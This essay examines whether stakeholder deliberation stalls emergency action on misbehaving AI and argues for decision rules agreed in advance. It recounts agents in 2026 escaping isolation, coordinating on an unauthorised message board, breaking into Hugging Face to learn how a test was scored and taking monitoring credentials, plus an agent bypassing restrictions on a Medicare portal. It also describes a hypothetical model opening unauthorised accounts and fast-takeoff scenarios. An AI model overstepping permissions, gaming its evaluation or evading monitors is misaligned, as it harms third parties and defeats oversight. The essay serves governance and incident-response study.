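# Deliberative paralysis in AI emergencies and decision rules agreed in advance

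## Why might stakeholder deliberation block action in an AI emergency?

Deliberative paralysis is the failure to act in time because a required deliberation has not finished or cannot reach a result. In debates about artificial intelligence, the worry is particularly about the proposal that the people AI systems affect, and not only the companies that build them, should decide what those systems are for and what counts as safe. They or their representatives would deliberate, exchanging reasons before a decision with room to dissent. Critics ask what happens when a system is already doing harm and there is no time to deliberate.

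Suppose that at nine in the evening a developer calls the duty official of a national AI agency about one of its frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time). Several hundred firms use the model, and since the afternoon it has been opening accounts on outside servers without permission. The company's engineers have tried twice to restrict it and failed. They suspect a loss of control, meaning that an AI system is acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot reliably stop. The official can have the model shut off everywhere tonight, but three hospitals use it to schedule their operating theatres and an ambulance service uses it to route calls. If the engineers have misread their logs, the shut-off may itself cause deaths. If they are right, copies of the model may be running by morning where nobody can reach them. This is an AI emergency, a situation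 in which an AI system is causing or about to cause severe harm and delay makes the harm worse or irreversible. The stakeholders are everyone involved in or affected by the system, including patients who have never heard of it.

The official might freeze even without consulting anybody. In work described by the VCU Wilder School, Christopher Whyte ran emergency managers and national security professionals through simulated attacks. They hesitated more, and doubted their own abilities more, when the threat came entirely from AI than when human hackers were behind it. Research summarised by the British Psychological Society suggests that anticipated regret is one reason people delay decisions when acting is most vital. So a slow response is not by itself evidence against deliberation, because the objection concerns the extra delay that a duty to deliberate would add.

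### What advocates of deliberation ask for

Advocates of stakeholder deliberation want more than consultation. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues that AI governance should empower communities to define AI's priorities, constraints and uses. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* criticizes AI companies' public-input exercises because the companies control the agenda and are not bound by the results. The objection that deliberation could block emergency action depends on this demand for binding power, since a purely advisory panel cannot block anything.

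*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes normative uncertainty from normative indeterminacy to explain why safety, which looks like a job for engineers, needs deliberation. Under normative uncertainty, a system lacks information about what people want but could in principle learn it by watching them. Under normative indeterminacy, no standard or consensus yet defines acceptable behaviour in the system's setting, so its specification stays incomplete however much data anyone collects.

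Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2020), in an earlier paper titled *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate the problem with Rekognition, Amazon's image-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with a database of arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for a high-risk task. Both sides cared about protection from harm. For Amazon that meant a tool that performs as agreed with its customers, while for the ACLU it meant that nobody should have to get a police misidentification corrected after the fact. Measuring the error rate more accurately would not settle which meaning should govern.

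Dobbe and colleagues apply the philosopher Ruth Chang's notion of parity to conflicts of this kind. Two options are on a par when they matter to a comparable degree, but neither is better and they are not equal. Choosing between them is a hard choice, and someone has to decide what to stand for. Chang had a single chooser in mind, whereas Dobbe and colleagues consider many stakeholders with different interests and unequal power. This makes the choice political, and they do not want developers to make it on everyone else's behalf.

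This means feedback channels at every stage of a system's life. The people deciding what a system is for have to include enough perspectives and still arrive at workable requirements. Developers choosing what the system will model risk leaving out important features or representing them badly. During optimisation, a system can meet its specification and still behave unsafely in its real setting. After deployment, people need either a way to leave (exit) or a way to be heard (voice). The stages form a cycle, so a conflict that surfaces late can reopen an early decision.

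The channels must also carry dissent, which the paper defines as deliberate feedback that falls outside earlier inputs and challenges the grounds for consensus. This draws on the political philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, for whom dissent keeps a majority's decision experimental instead of merely imposed. If dissent persists over what a system should model, the paper argues that not designing the system should remain an option.

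They conclude that deliberation is "the goal of AI Safety, not just the procedure by which it is ensured". They argue that the values at stake will stay unsettled, so a system is safe partly because people can keep contesting it. This matters for the objection. If deliberation is part of the goal, an official who skips it always loses something, even when skipping it is right. If it were only a means to safety, the official could replace it with a faster means and lose nothing.

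The underlying idea comes from system safety, the branch of engineering associated with Nancy Leveson. Dobbe and colleagues quote a passage by Leveson and Moses (2012) that describes safety as an emergent property, meaning that it arises from the interactions among a system's components and not from any one component alone. Engineers control it by constraining how the components behave and interact, and accidents happen when people fail to control or enforce those constraints adequately during development, design or operation. Dobbe and colleagues count people, processes and organisations among the components. The model in the case may have passed every test in isolation, and the fault could lie in how the firms set its permissions, in monitoring that took until evening to raise an alarm, or in the lack of anybody with the authority to switch it off. Deliberation has a role in this approach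 because somebody must decide which constraints are worth enforcing. But critics can also use the approach to argue that a constraint is weak if nobody may enforce it before a meeting has taken place.

### The objection in four premises

Set out in steps, the objection runs as follows.

1. Some AI emergencies leave only hours or days in which to act.
2. An urgent measure is legitimate only if stakeholders have first deliberated on it.
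3. That deliberation takes longer than the emergency allows.
4. The harm done in the meantime is irreversible.

It follows that in some emergencies an official must either act too late or act illegitimately.

"Deliberative paralysis" does not seem to be an established term in writing on AI, and the nearest published arguments supply only some of these steps. In the most developed of them, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assume, without arguing for it, a transition to machines that greatly outstrip human intelligence, and infer that governance may have to move unusually fast. Governments might need to change constitutions quickly and impose global arrangements in far less time than a treaty takes. They add that the usual grounds for political participation (it brings in information, it gets interests represented, it may be good in itself) would need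 to be re-examined in such a world. Their argument covers urgency and slowness at the scale of treaties and constitutions, but not a stakeholder forum with a veto over one shut-off.

*The Odyssean Process* (Odyssean Institute, 2023) proposed combining expert judgement, modelling and citizens' deliberation to plan for catastrophic risks. In a forum thread, a commenter, JamesN, gave a blunter version of the objection. JamesN argued that nobody can consistently predict the worst shocks, so the ability to decide quickly matters at least as much as planning, as Covid showed. JamesN also doubted that citizens' assemblies suit such risks, because they have succeeded mainly on moral questions such as abortion. This is close to the full objection to deliberation in an AI emergency, but it concerns catastrophes in general.

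Other versions of the argument are less directly about emergencies. The blog post *When deliberation meets reality* calls consensus slow by design and asks why people abandon better methods of analysis when they matter most. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) uses "policy paralysis" to mean the fear that constant experiment and revision would keep regulators from making bold moves. Hakuzimana, Adekoya and Kubiak, in a fellowship report, describe a mismatch between democratic procedure and the pace of AI, which concerns policymaking rather than a single emergency. None of these critics defends the premise that legitimacy requires prior deliberation. They take it from the people they are criticising, who may or may not apply it to emergencies.

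### Which premise each reply denies

Anyone who defends deliberation has to reject at least one premise of the objection. The premise that emergencies move too fast for deliberation can partly be tested by measuring how fast real incidents unfold. The extreme case is the "fast takeoff" described in *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which machines may go from human-level to superintelligent in only minutes. That scenario is hypothetical, but the objection doesn't depend on it, because even an emergency that unfolds over a single evening would leave too little time to deliberate.

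Another response to urgency is to use policy to create more time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that many social processes, including legislation, are slow and can't be sped up at will, so racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) raises the risk by undercutting society's ability to respond. Bostrom and colleagues also name an alternative to rapid decision-making, the capacity to moderate the pace of development until slower processes can cope. This is a reasonable policy and would probably make emergencies rarer. But it does little for an official who has only hours to act, because slowing the industry doesn't add time once a model has escaped its limits.

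Others deny that deliberation has to be slow. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) concedes that democratic systems can be very slow but says that investment in new deliberative methods could change this. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) goes further and imagines AI agents acting as democratic representatives. These agents would use structured models of their constituents' values to respond at machine speed to situations nobody has voted on. The paper leaves open how they could stay legitimate when they act too fast for human oversight in real time. It would also be awkward to ask one set of AI systems to authorise shutting off another when trust in such systems is lowest.

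The strongest evidence that deliberation is slow comes from its supporters. In *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) propose using language models to prompt reflection, summarise thousands of contributions and moderate debate, at little extra cost per participant. They still call deliberation "inherently slow". On their account, software can speed up reading and sorting, but people need time to understand other views and revise their own, and rushing them would sacrifice the change of mind that gives deliberation its democratic value. It therefore seems safe to assume that deliberation would be too slow for a decision due by morning.

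Some harms from delay can't be undone. Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, whereas a bank can reverse a fraudulent transfer and a firm can restore its servers from backups. These irreversible harms are enough to support the objection to deliberation, even though other harms from delay can be repaired.

The critics' case is weakest on legitimacy. One reply is that deliberation need not come before action. The official could order a provisional stop, which takes effect at once and which others then review and either extend or lift. Because later deliberation can undo it, the stop arguably needs less justification than a permanent ban would. However, the hospitals would lose their scheduling system before anyone had consulted them.

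The other reply is to keep deliberation before action, but to deliberate about a rule for such emergencies instead of the measure needed in the current one. The Odyssean Institute gave roughly this answer to JamesN. It estimated that an assembly would take a few months, but denied that time was the real bottleneck. It argued that well-prepared and badly prepared administrations can both act quickly, and that they differ in what they have ready.

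### Aims, urgent measures and execution

Much of the objection's force comes from treating three decisions as one. Choosing a system's *aims* means settling what the model may do, for whose benefit, and how much risk to hospital patients is worth accepting to protect people elsewhere. Choosing an *urgent measure* means deciding tonight between a full shut-off, a block on outside connections, and a shut-off that spares the hospitals. *Execution* means revoking access keys, stopping servers, warning the hospitals and searching for copies. A nurse or a patient may have a great deal to say about the aims, but has little to add about the order in which engineers stop the servers.

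Dobbe and colleagues write mainly about aims, but they also touch on preparing for execution. They say that those who develop or manage a system should specify how to identify, contest and reduce hazards, what the failsafe mechanisms are, and who is responsible for mitigating harm after an accident. They also cite technical work on controllers that switch from learning to a safety mode to prevent disasters, which is a small decision made in advance. They don't discuss how to choose an urgent measure under time pressure, so it would be wrong to criticize them for wanting an official to convene a citizens' assembly first.

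The deliberation framework makes no exemption for emergencies, and it transfers badly to them because deadlock has a different effect. Before a system exists, unresolved dissent counts in favour of not building it, which protects people by leaving the world roughly as it was. In an emergency, unresolved dissent leaves the model running and people exposed, unless somebody has settled beforehand that deadlock means "stop".

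The official also cannot avoid the objection by classifying the shut-off as a matter of execution. Weighing the hospitals' patients against strangers whom the escaped copies might harm looks very much like a hard choice in Chang's sense, and calling it technical would only hide who made it. The objection therefore still applies, but only to urgent measures that involve a real conflict of values and that nobody has discussed before.

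The main answer to this narrower objection is a pre-committed decision rule, which sets out in advance who will do what, and how soon, if a stated condition is met. For the case above, it might read: if a model opens connections outside its permissions and two attempts to restrict it fail, the duty official halts every use except listed medical ones within the hour, and the order lapses after 72 hours unless a review board renews it. The unauthorised connections and failed attempts are the trigger, the observable condition that activates the rule. Two failed attempts is the threshold, the level at which the trigger counts as met. The official holds emergency authority, a power to order urgent measures without the usual procedure, and the 72-hour limit is a sunset. AI developers have written related rules for themselves. In an if-then commitment, a company pledges that if a model reaches a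 stated capability, its development or release will wait until stated protections are in place. Companies publish such pledges in documents called frontier safety policies.

Stakeholders could debate every clause of the official's rule for months, including the exception for hospitals, leaving only its execution for the night of the emergency. People disagree about whether stakeholders can settle a conflict of values before they have seen the emergency. The rule can also fail through a false alarm, where the trigger fires without an emergency, or a missed alarm, where an emergency comes and the trigger does not fire. A missed alarm is another form of the problem JamesN complains about. If the model does damage entirely through connections that its permissions allow, the rule never applies, and the official must again decide alone before morning.

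## How much time do AI emergencies leave, and what uses it up?

The model had been opening accounts since the afternoon, but the duty official's telephone didn't ring until nine in the evening, so several hours had passed before anyone could deliberate. Dividing the response to an emergency into four stages helps show how much time a duty to deliberate would use up. *Detection* runs from the first harmful act until somebody notices that something is wrong. *Attribution* means finding out which system is responsible and telling someone who can stop it. *Decision* is choosing an urgent measure, and *execution* is carrying it out. The stages can overlap, because a team may stop a system before it understands what the system did.

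A duty to consult stakeholders lengthens only the decision, so it matters whether the delays in real incidents come from deciding or from something else. Two incidents from 2026 have dated records detailed enough to check this.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent is a model that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as running programs.) OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, and it had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. It intended the agents to be isolated from the internet and from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behaviour with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*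 (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack's apparent purpose was to learn how the test was scored.

The fullest chronology comes from the technical report that OpenAI published that August. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data were affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems, and on 20 July the company concluded that its own agents were the likely source of the attack. It told the public on 21 July. (Some chronologies, such as the one by Forlini (2026),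 in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, start the attack on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing it from outside Hugging Face.)

Detection took the most time. At OpenAI, eleven days passed between when the agents reached the internet and the alert that triggered the main response. OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face, which had ended six days before that alert. METR found that a large fraction of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July but could not explain why.

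Hugging Face was quicker, but it also lost time. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attackers moved through its systems over a weekend and that the company detected them "earlier this week". The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT firm noze, reports that several security systems produced signals during the attack, but their priority was never raised and nobody put them together in time.

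OpenAI took about a day after the alert to attribute the incident. Hugging Face took about a week and probably couldn't have done it alone. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs how the companies made the link almost by accident. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face passwords among the files their agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it already had, and it became clear that both companies were investigating the same incident.

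OpenAI decided quickly on 19 July. It began stopping the tests that day, before it had linked them to Hugging Face, and in the first hours of 20 July it removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and closed hundreds of the storage areas the agents had used for messages. Wider measures took longer. OpenAI reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models by 23 July, halted training and use of the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July that it had missed earlier. It may have spent some of those days deciding how far to go, as well as carrying out the measures.

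The most damaging decision came three weeks earlier and took hardly any time. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents using an internal service as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the flagged activity among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The agents' activity brought the service down on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, one day before the agents got out again.

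The on-call staff on 27 June misjudged the evidence in front of them, perhaps partly because they lacked evidence other people held. Nobody was waiting for a committee. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that an internal team had seen an agent using the message board, and forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not see the significance of this. More consultation inside the company might have helped, so it may be wrong to treat consultation purely as lost time.

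This reading rests on OpenAI's own account. METR's investigators had agreed with OpenAI that the company's response was outside their scope, so nobody independent has confirmed who decided what on 27 June or why.

OpenAI now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying action. If those staff cannot conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff who were in doubt would have had to pause the 27 June test, which went on because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. OpenAI also plans to clarify who has the right to pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that this had not been clear enough. The company claims that its present monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but the company made the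 claim when it already knew the details of the incident.

### The Medicare portal

The second case was far less harmful and far slower. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines bypassed restrictions on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, and read non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. Ministers called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, so this was hardly an emergency, but it shows how an AI company's warning reaches a government.

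OpenAI found the intrusion only because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to review its models' past behaviour. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament, reports that the company's security team had recorded the intrusion by 12 August. Detection therefore took up to 55 days. The Australian government had not noticed the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

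OpenAI took another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff checked that inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. They saw the message on a Friday afternoon, about 36 hours after it arrived, and began testing the claim on the Monday. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard nine days after the email. Even then, ministers were unsure what the agent had done. They gained confidence only after OpenAI's engineers went through the details with officials on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

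Detection and attribution took up almost all of this time. The 29 days are the hardest to excuse, because OpenAI already knew which system was responsible and the government did not. Albanese said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had conceded that the company's protocols were not up to scratch. Faster decisions in Canberra would not have shortened this gap, because nobody there knew until 11 September that there was a decision to make. A legal deadline for reporting might shorten similar gaps.

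### When people did have to ask permission

Neither company had a duty to consult anyone before acting, so the two incidents show only that response can be slow without such a duty, and not that the duty would be harmless. Two industrial accidents are more relevant to the objection, because in both, the people at the controls had to ask someone else before acting.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, lost control of an oil well, and eleven people died. The rig had an emergency disconnect, a system meant to seal the well and release the rig from it. The offshore installation manager was in command while the rig was attached to the well, and the captain was in command while it was moving or in an emergency. The US Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation* (2011) found that nobody transferred command when the explosions began, and that the captain asked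 the manager for permission to disconnect. According to *Deep Water* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, 2011), the subsea engineer stood at the panel on the bridge and said he needed permission. One manager gave it, but somebody shouted that only the installation manager could. The installation manager, half blinded by the blast, then shouted yes.

The engineer pressed the disconnect button, but the rig stayed attached to the well. BP's investigators put the attempt about seven minutes after the first explosion and thought it very likely that the explosions and fire had already disabled the disconnect. If so, the argument over permission made little difference, because the disconnect could have worked only before the explosions. BP estimated that oil and gas had been flowing into the well for about 45 minutes before drilling mud spilled onto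 the rig. The Commission found that the crew had missed signs of this in the pressure readings. Unclear authority was a defect, and the Coast Guard thought it might have affected the decision to disconnect, but the crew lost more time by not detecting the flow sooner.

The balance is harder to judge at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. After the tsunami of 11 March 2011 cut off the plant's power, staff could not read most of their instruments, and for hours they wrongly believed that an emergency cooling system on the first reactor was working. Shortly before midnight they got a pressure reading that was far too high. Minutes later the superintendent, Masao Yoshida, told them to prepare to vent the reactor, releasing radioactive steam before the pressure broke the containment. The venting succeeded about 14 hours later, at around half past two the next afternoon.

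The *Interim Report* (2011) of the investigation committee appointed by the Japanese government traced most of those 14 hours of delay to the work of venting, not to the politicians. The plant's owner, TEPCO, asked the government to approve the venting, and the government agreed at about half past one in the morning, while the staff were still preparing. Without power, workers had to open valves by hand in darkness and high radiation, and one team had to turn back. They also waited until they heard that people living nearby had left. Stakeholders would probably have demanded a delay of this last kind, which resembles the exception for hospitals in the official's case.

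The dispute over cooling the same reactor with seawater comes closest to deliberative paralysis. Pumping began at about seven in the evening on 12 March, while officials in the prime minister's office were still discussing whether seawater might restart the nuclear reaction. A TEPCO executive there telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop because the prime minister had not yet approved, and TEPCO's headquarters went along. Yoshida announced a halt for headquarters to hear, but he had quietly told his staff to keep pumping, so the reactor went on receiving water. *The Official Report of the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), produced by a commission that Japan's parliament set up, criticised the prime minister's office more broadly for intervening directly in the plant's work and confusing the chain of command.

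Consultation can nearly stop an urgent measure, as it did at Fukushima. The people consulted there were company executives and the cabinet, not residents. The problem was that nobody had settled whether the superintendent needed approval. If a rule had already allowed him to use seawater on his own authority, the officials could have kept discussing the physics while the pumps ran. That rule would not have helped during the hours on 11 March when the staff thought the cooling system was working.

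### How long deliberation takes

The incidents ran for days or weeks, whereas formal deliberation usually takes months. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly, 99 citizens chaired by a judge, began considering abortion in late November 2016 and voted on its recommendations in late April 2017. OpenAI invited proposals for "democratic inputs" to AI in May 2023, paid ten teams to test methods, and published the lessons in January 2024. The European Commission appointed 52 experts in June 2018, and they published ethics guidelines for AI in April 2019. A standing body built for emergencies can be much faster. The World Health Organization's emergency committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 January 2020, split over whether to advise declaring an international emergency, and advised doing so on 30 January.

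| Process | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident: agents reach the internet, until OpenAI's main alert | 8–19 July 2026 | 11 days |
| Hugging Face incident: alert, until OpenAI links its agents to the attack | 19–20 July 2026 | about 1 day |
| Hugging Face incident: link, until OpenAI halts all training and use of the main model | 20–25 July 2026 | 5 days |
| Medicare portal: access, until OpenAI records it | 18 June–12 August 2026 | up to 55 days |
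| Medicare portal: record, until OpenAI emails the agency | 12 August–10 September 2026 | 29 days |
| Medicare portal: email, until the Prime Minister's office hears | 10–19 September 2026 | 9 days |
| World Health Organization emergency committee: first meeting to advice | 22–30 January 2020 | 8 days |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion: first meeting on the subject to vote | November 2016–April 2017 | 5 months |
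| OpenAI's programme on democratic inputs: call to published lessons | May 2023–January 2024 | nearly 8 months |
| European expert group on AI: appointment to guidelines | June 2018–April 2019 | 10 months |

The figures for deliberation measure somewhat different things, and none includes the time it took to set up the body. These differences don't matter here because all the figures are far longer than the most important one, the single day between OpenAI's alert and its first containment measures. If OpenAI had needed a citizens' assembly's consent on 19 July, it would have waited until about late December. Even the World Health Organization's committee would have taken a week.

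This supports the premise that deliberation takes longer than an emergency allows, but not the stronger claim, common among critics, that deliberation is what makes responses slow. Detecting the Medicare intrusion involved no deliberation, yet it took roughly seven times as long as the World Health Organization's committee took to reach its advice.

### Can deliberation be made faster?

Defenders of deliberation can point out that the Irish assembly met on only five weekends in those five months, so its members spent about ten days in session. The rest of the time went on gathering evidence, preparing speakers and letting members return to their jobs. A standing panel with members already chosen and briefed could skip much of this, which is roughly how an emergency committee manages to meet within days.

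AI tools can save more time by helping to draft text that a divided group can accept, which is slow work for people. Tessler, Bakker, Jarrett and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested a language model as a mediator for small groups in the United Kingdom. Each participant wrote an opinion on a political question. The model drafted several statements of the group's shared views, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the best overall ranking. Participants criticised it and the model revised it. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

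But these tools save time on drafting and sorting. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, who favour such tools, accept that people still need time to understand one another and change their minds. A group that approves a well-drafted statement in an hour may have accepted the wording without resolving its disagreements. Faster deliberation also cannot supply missing evidence. At noon on 19 July, OpenAI knew that something unusual was happening to some credentials, but nobody could have told a panel whose systems were at risk.

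AI tools may do more good by shortening the earlier stages. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with help from a language model that sorted security signals. It then used AI agents to go through a log of more than 17,000 events, which it says took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first had safeguards that blocked its requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. Hugging Face had to switch to a model it could run on its own machines and now advises others to have one ready before an incident.

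METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, spread over almost three weeks, and used about $400,000 worth of computing credits. They still had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The Decoder reports that METR expects a full investigation of such an incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months. However, an official doesn't need to know why a model misbehaves to switch it off.

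### Could a catastrophe unfold in minutes or hours?

There is now stronger evidence that AI emergencies can unfold very quickly. Once the agents could run commands on a single Hugging Face server, they gained administrator-level access across several of the company's computing clusters in less than 13 hours. Events moved faster still on OpenAI's own systems, where an alert sounded at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43 agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool, and by 15:59 they had full control of one of the underlying machines. The agents did the worst of this damage after the alert, while people were still working out what it meant. OpenAI concluded that safeguards must "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

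There is also a reasonable case that AI emergencies can leave time to act. The agents first posted to a message board in May, two months before they attacked anyone. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions against Hugging Face failed. They worked at cross purposes, and the attack took days. No one was hurt, and neither of the 2026 incidents came close to large-scale, irreversible harm. The rapid takeoff that Bostrom described remains hypothetical, and the incidents look more like a slow accumulation of access that people had several chances to interrupt.

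The two sides measure different intervals, though. Sceptics count from the first sign of trouble and arrive at weeks, but officials can't start deliberating until somebody recognises that sign. Measured from then, the Hugging Face incident left OpenAI a few hours to protect its own systems and no time to protect Hugging Face. Better monitoring would therefore do more than anything else to increase the time for deliberation, since detecting a problem a day sooner would leave another day for the decision.

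A catastrophe that unfolded in minutes would be too fast for stakeholder deliberation, but also for a lone official with complete authority and for OpenAI's 30-minute rule. An emergency that leaves two weeks might allow a prepared panel to meet. The objection that deliberation is too slow is therefore strongest for emergencies in between, when one person has time to decide but a group does not, as in OpenAI's experience on 19 July. For anything faster, OpenAI is working on a mechanism that would end a test automatically if the staff it pages don't respond.

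## When is a rule made in advance better than a decision made on the day?

The duty official can decide before morning, but a group of stakeholders can't. If the group had agreed on a rule months earlier, it would in effect have taken part in the decision, though without knowing what would happen. Lawyers and economists have studied this trade-off between having time to deliberate and knowing the circumstances for decades, mostly without AI in mind.

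### Who does the deciding, and when

In *Second-Order Decisions* (1998), Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit define a second-order decision as a strategy that people choose before a case arises, to avoid an ordinary decision or make it easier. They assume that rational people try to minimise the total burden of deciding and harm from mistakes. A rule takes a lot of thought beforehand and little on the day. Delegation takes less thought beforehand and leaves the hard work to somebody else. Flipping a coin, or taking one small step and waiting, takes little thought at any time. People can also think hard both beforehand and on the day. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's examples of this are Hamlet and dysfunctional governments, and they list paralysis among its drawbacks. A country that debated its emergency rule for a year and still required a forum's consent during an emergency would fit this description.

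They favour a rule over a delegate when people need to plan around the outcome, when the drafters are confident that they can write an accurate rule that people will follow, or when nobody can be trusted with the power. Delegation does better when a body cannot agree on a workable rule. Deliberating early may therefore not cure deliberative paralysis. Stakeholders who can't agree whether hospital patients or strangers should come first may be just as stuck in advance as they would be during the emergency. Being stuck in advance is much less dangerous, but only if some default applies until they agree.

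The wording of a rule also matters. Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit distinguish a rule with exceptions from a presumption. If the rule is "halt every use except medical ones", an official who cannot tell whether a customer is a hospital has no justification either for stopping the service or for leaving it on. A presumption, such as "halt every use unless someone shows that it is medical", lets the official act without knowing. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is a presumption in favour of pausing. The official will lack most of the relevant facts at nine in the evening, so the choice of presumption may matter more than the exact threshold.

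### Does a rule pay for itself if nobody uses it?

The economics of lawmaking gives a reason not to write a rule in advance. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules, which lawmakers give content before people act, from standards, which get their content afterwards. "Halt the model within the hour" is a rule and "take proportionate measures" is a standard. A rule usually takes more effort to write, because the drafters have to work out answers for cases that may never arise, but a standard takes more effort to use, because somebody has to work out the answer each time. If a rule takes K more effort to write and saves s at each use, the extra effort is recovered after K/s uses. A speed limit is applied so often that it reaches that number quickly, but a rule for shutting off a frontier model might be used once or never, so the effort of writing it might not be recovered.

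Two things weaken this argument. In an emergency, each use of the rule prevents harm that a delay would have caused, so the first use alone could justify the work of drafting it. Alarms are also more common than emergencies, so officials would apply the rule several times for every real crisis.

The harder problem is that people learn little from rare events. Traffic engineers can change a speed limit after seeing its effects, but the drafters of a shut-off rule will have few results to look at. This undermines the confidence in accuracy that Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit ask for. Rules cover some cases they shouldn't and miss others they should cover, and without experience it is difficult to know which. Kaplow separates the timing of a law from its level of detail. Drafters can therefore refine a crude rule in advance by adding detail, such as the exception for hospitals, but only for situations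 they have thought of.

### Plans that lose their appeal

Rules save time, but another argument for them would apply even if the official could consult everyone instantly.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that making the best decision available at each point can lead to a worse result than committing to a rule in advance. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but once houses are there, it is best to protect them with dams. People will build because they expect this protection, and the government will then build the dams. The result is worse than if the government had credibly refused at the start. For the same reason, a government that looked only at the present would cancel every patent as soon as the invention existed. Before this paper, economists had a simple reason to prefer discretion in monetary policy. As Fischer (1988)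 recounts, a policymaker with discretion could always adopt whatever policy a good rule would require, so the rule seemed to add nothing.

Their two-period version shows where the loss comes from. Let S be an agreed measure of social welfare, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and π₁ and π₂ the government's policies. People's choices follow the functions X₁ and X₂, and X₁ depends on π₂ because people anticipate it. A government that waits until the second period chooses π₂ so that:

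(∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂π₂) + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

The best plan made at the start adds a term to the left-hand side:

(∂X₁/∂π₂)[∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂X₂/∂x₁)]

The factor ∂X₁/∂π₂ measures how much people's earlier behaviour responds to the policy they expect later. By the second period that behaviour is in the past, so a government choosing afresh ignores this response. Its choice is the same as the one made in advance only if the extra term is zero. The two can differ even when the government is well informed and unselfish and everyone agrees about S.

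The hospitals in the official's case are a bit like the houses. If managers expect the official to spare them, they have less reason to pay for a paper scheduling system as a fallback. When the emergency comes, a full shut-off would endanger patients, so the official leaves the model running in the hospitals. A credible rule to shut the model off everywhere would give managers a reason to keep the fallback, and the shut-off would then do less harm. This counts against the medical exception in the official's rule. Stakeholders might do better to limit the exception to a few hours, or to hospitals that have practised working without the model.

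The argument applies only where people adjust to what they expect. Kydland and Prescott contrast a game against nature with a game against rational agents, and an emergency that nobody had considered is closer to a game against nature. People also have to believe that the rule will be followed. Kydland and Prescott therefore want rules that are simple enough for any departure to be obvious, and that are hard to change "in all but emergency situations". That exception is workable for a central bank, but it would defeat a rule about emergencies because the official would always qualify for it. An emergency rule has to be hardest to change during an emergency, which is also when new facts are most likely to show that it is wrong.

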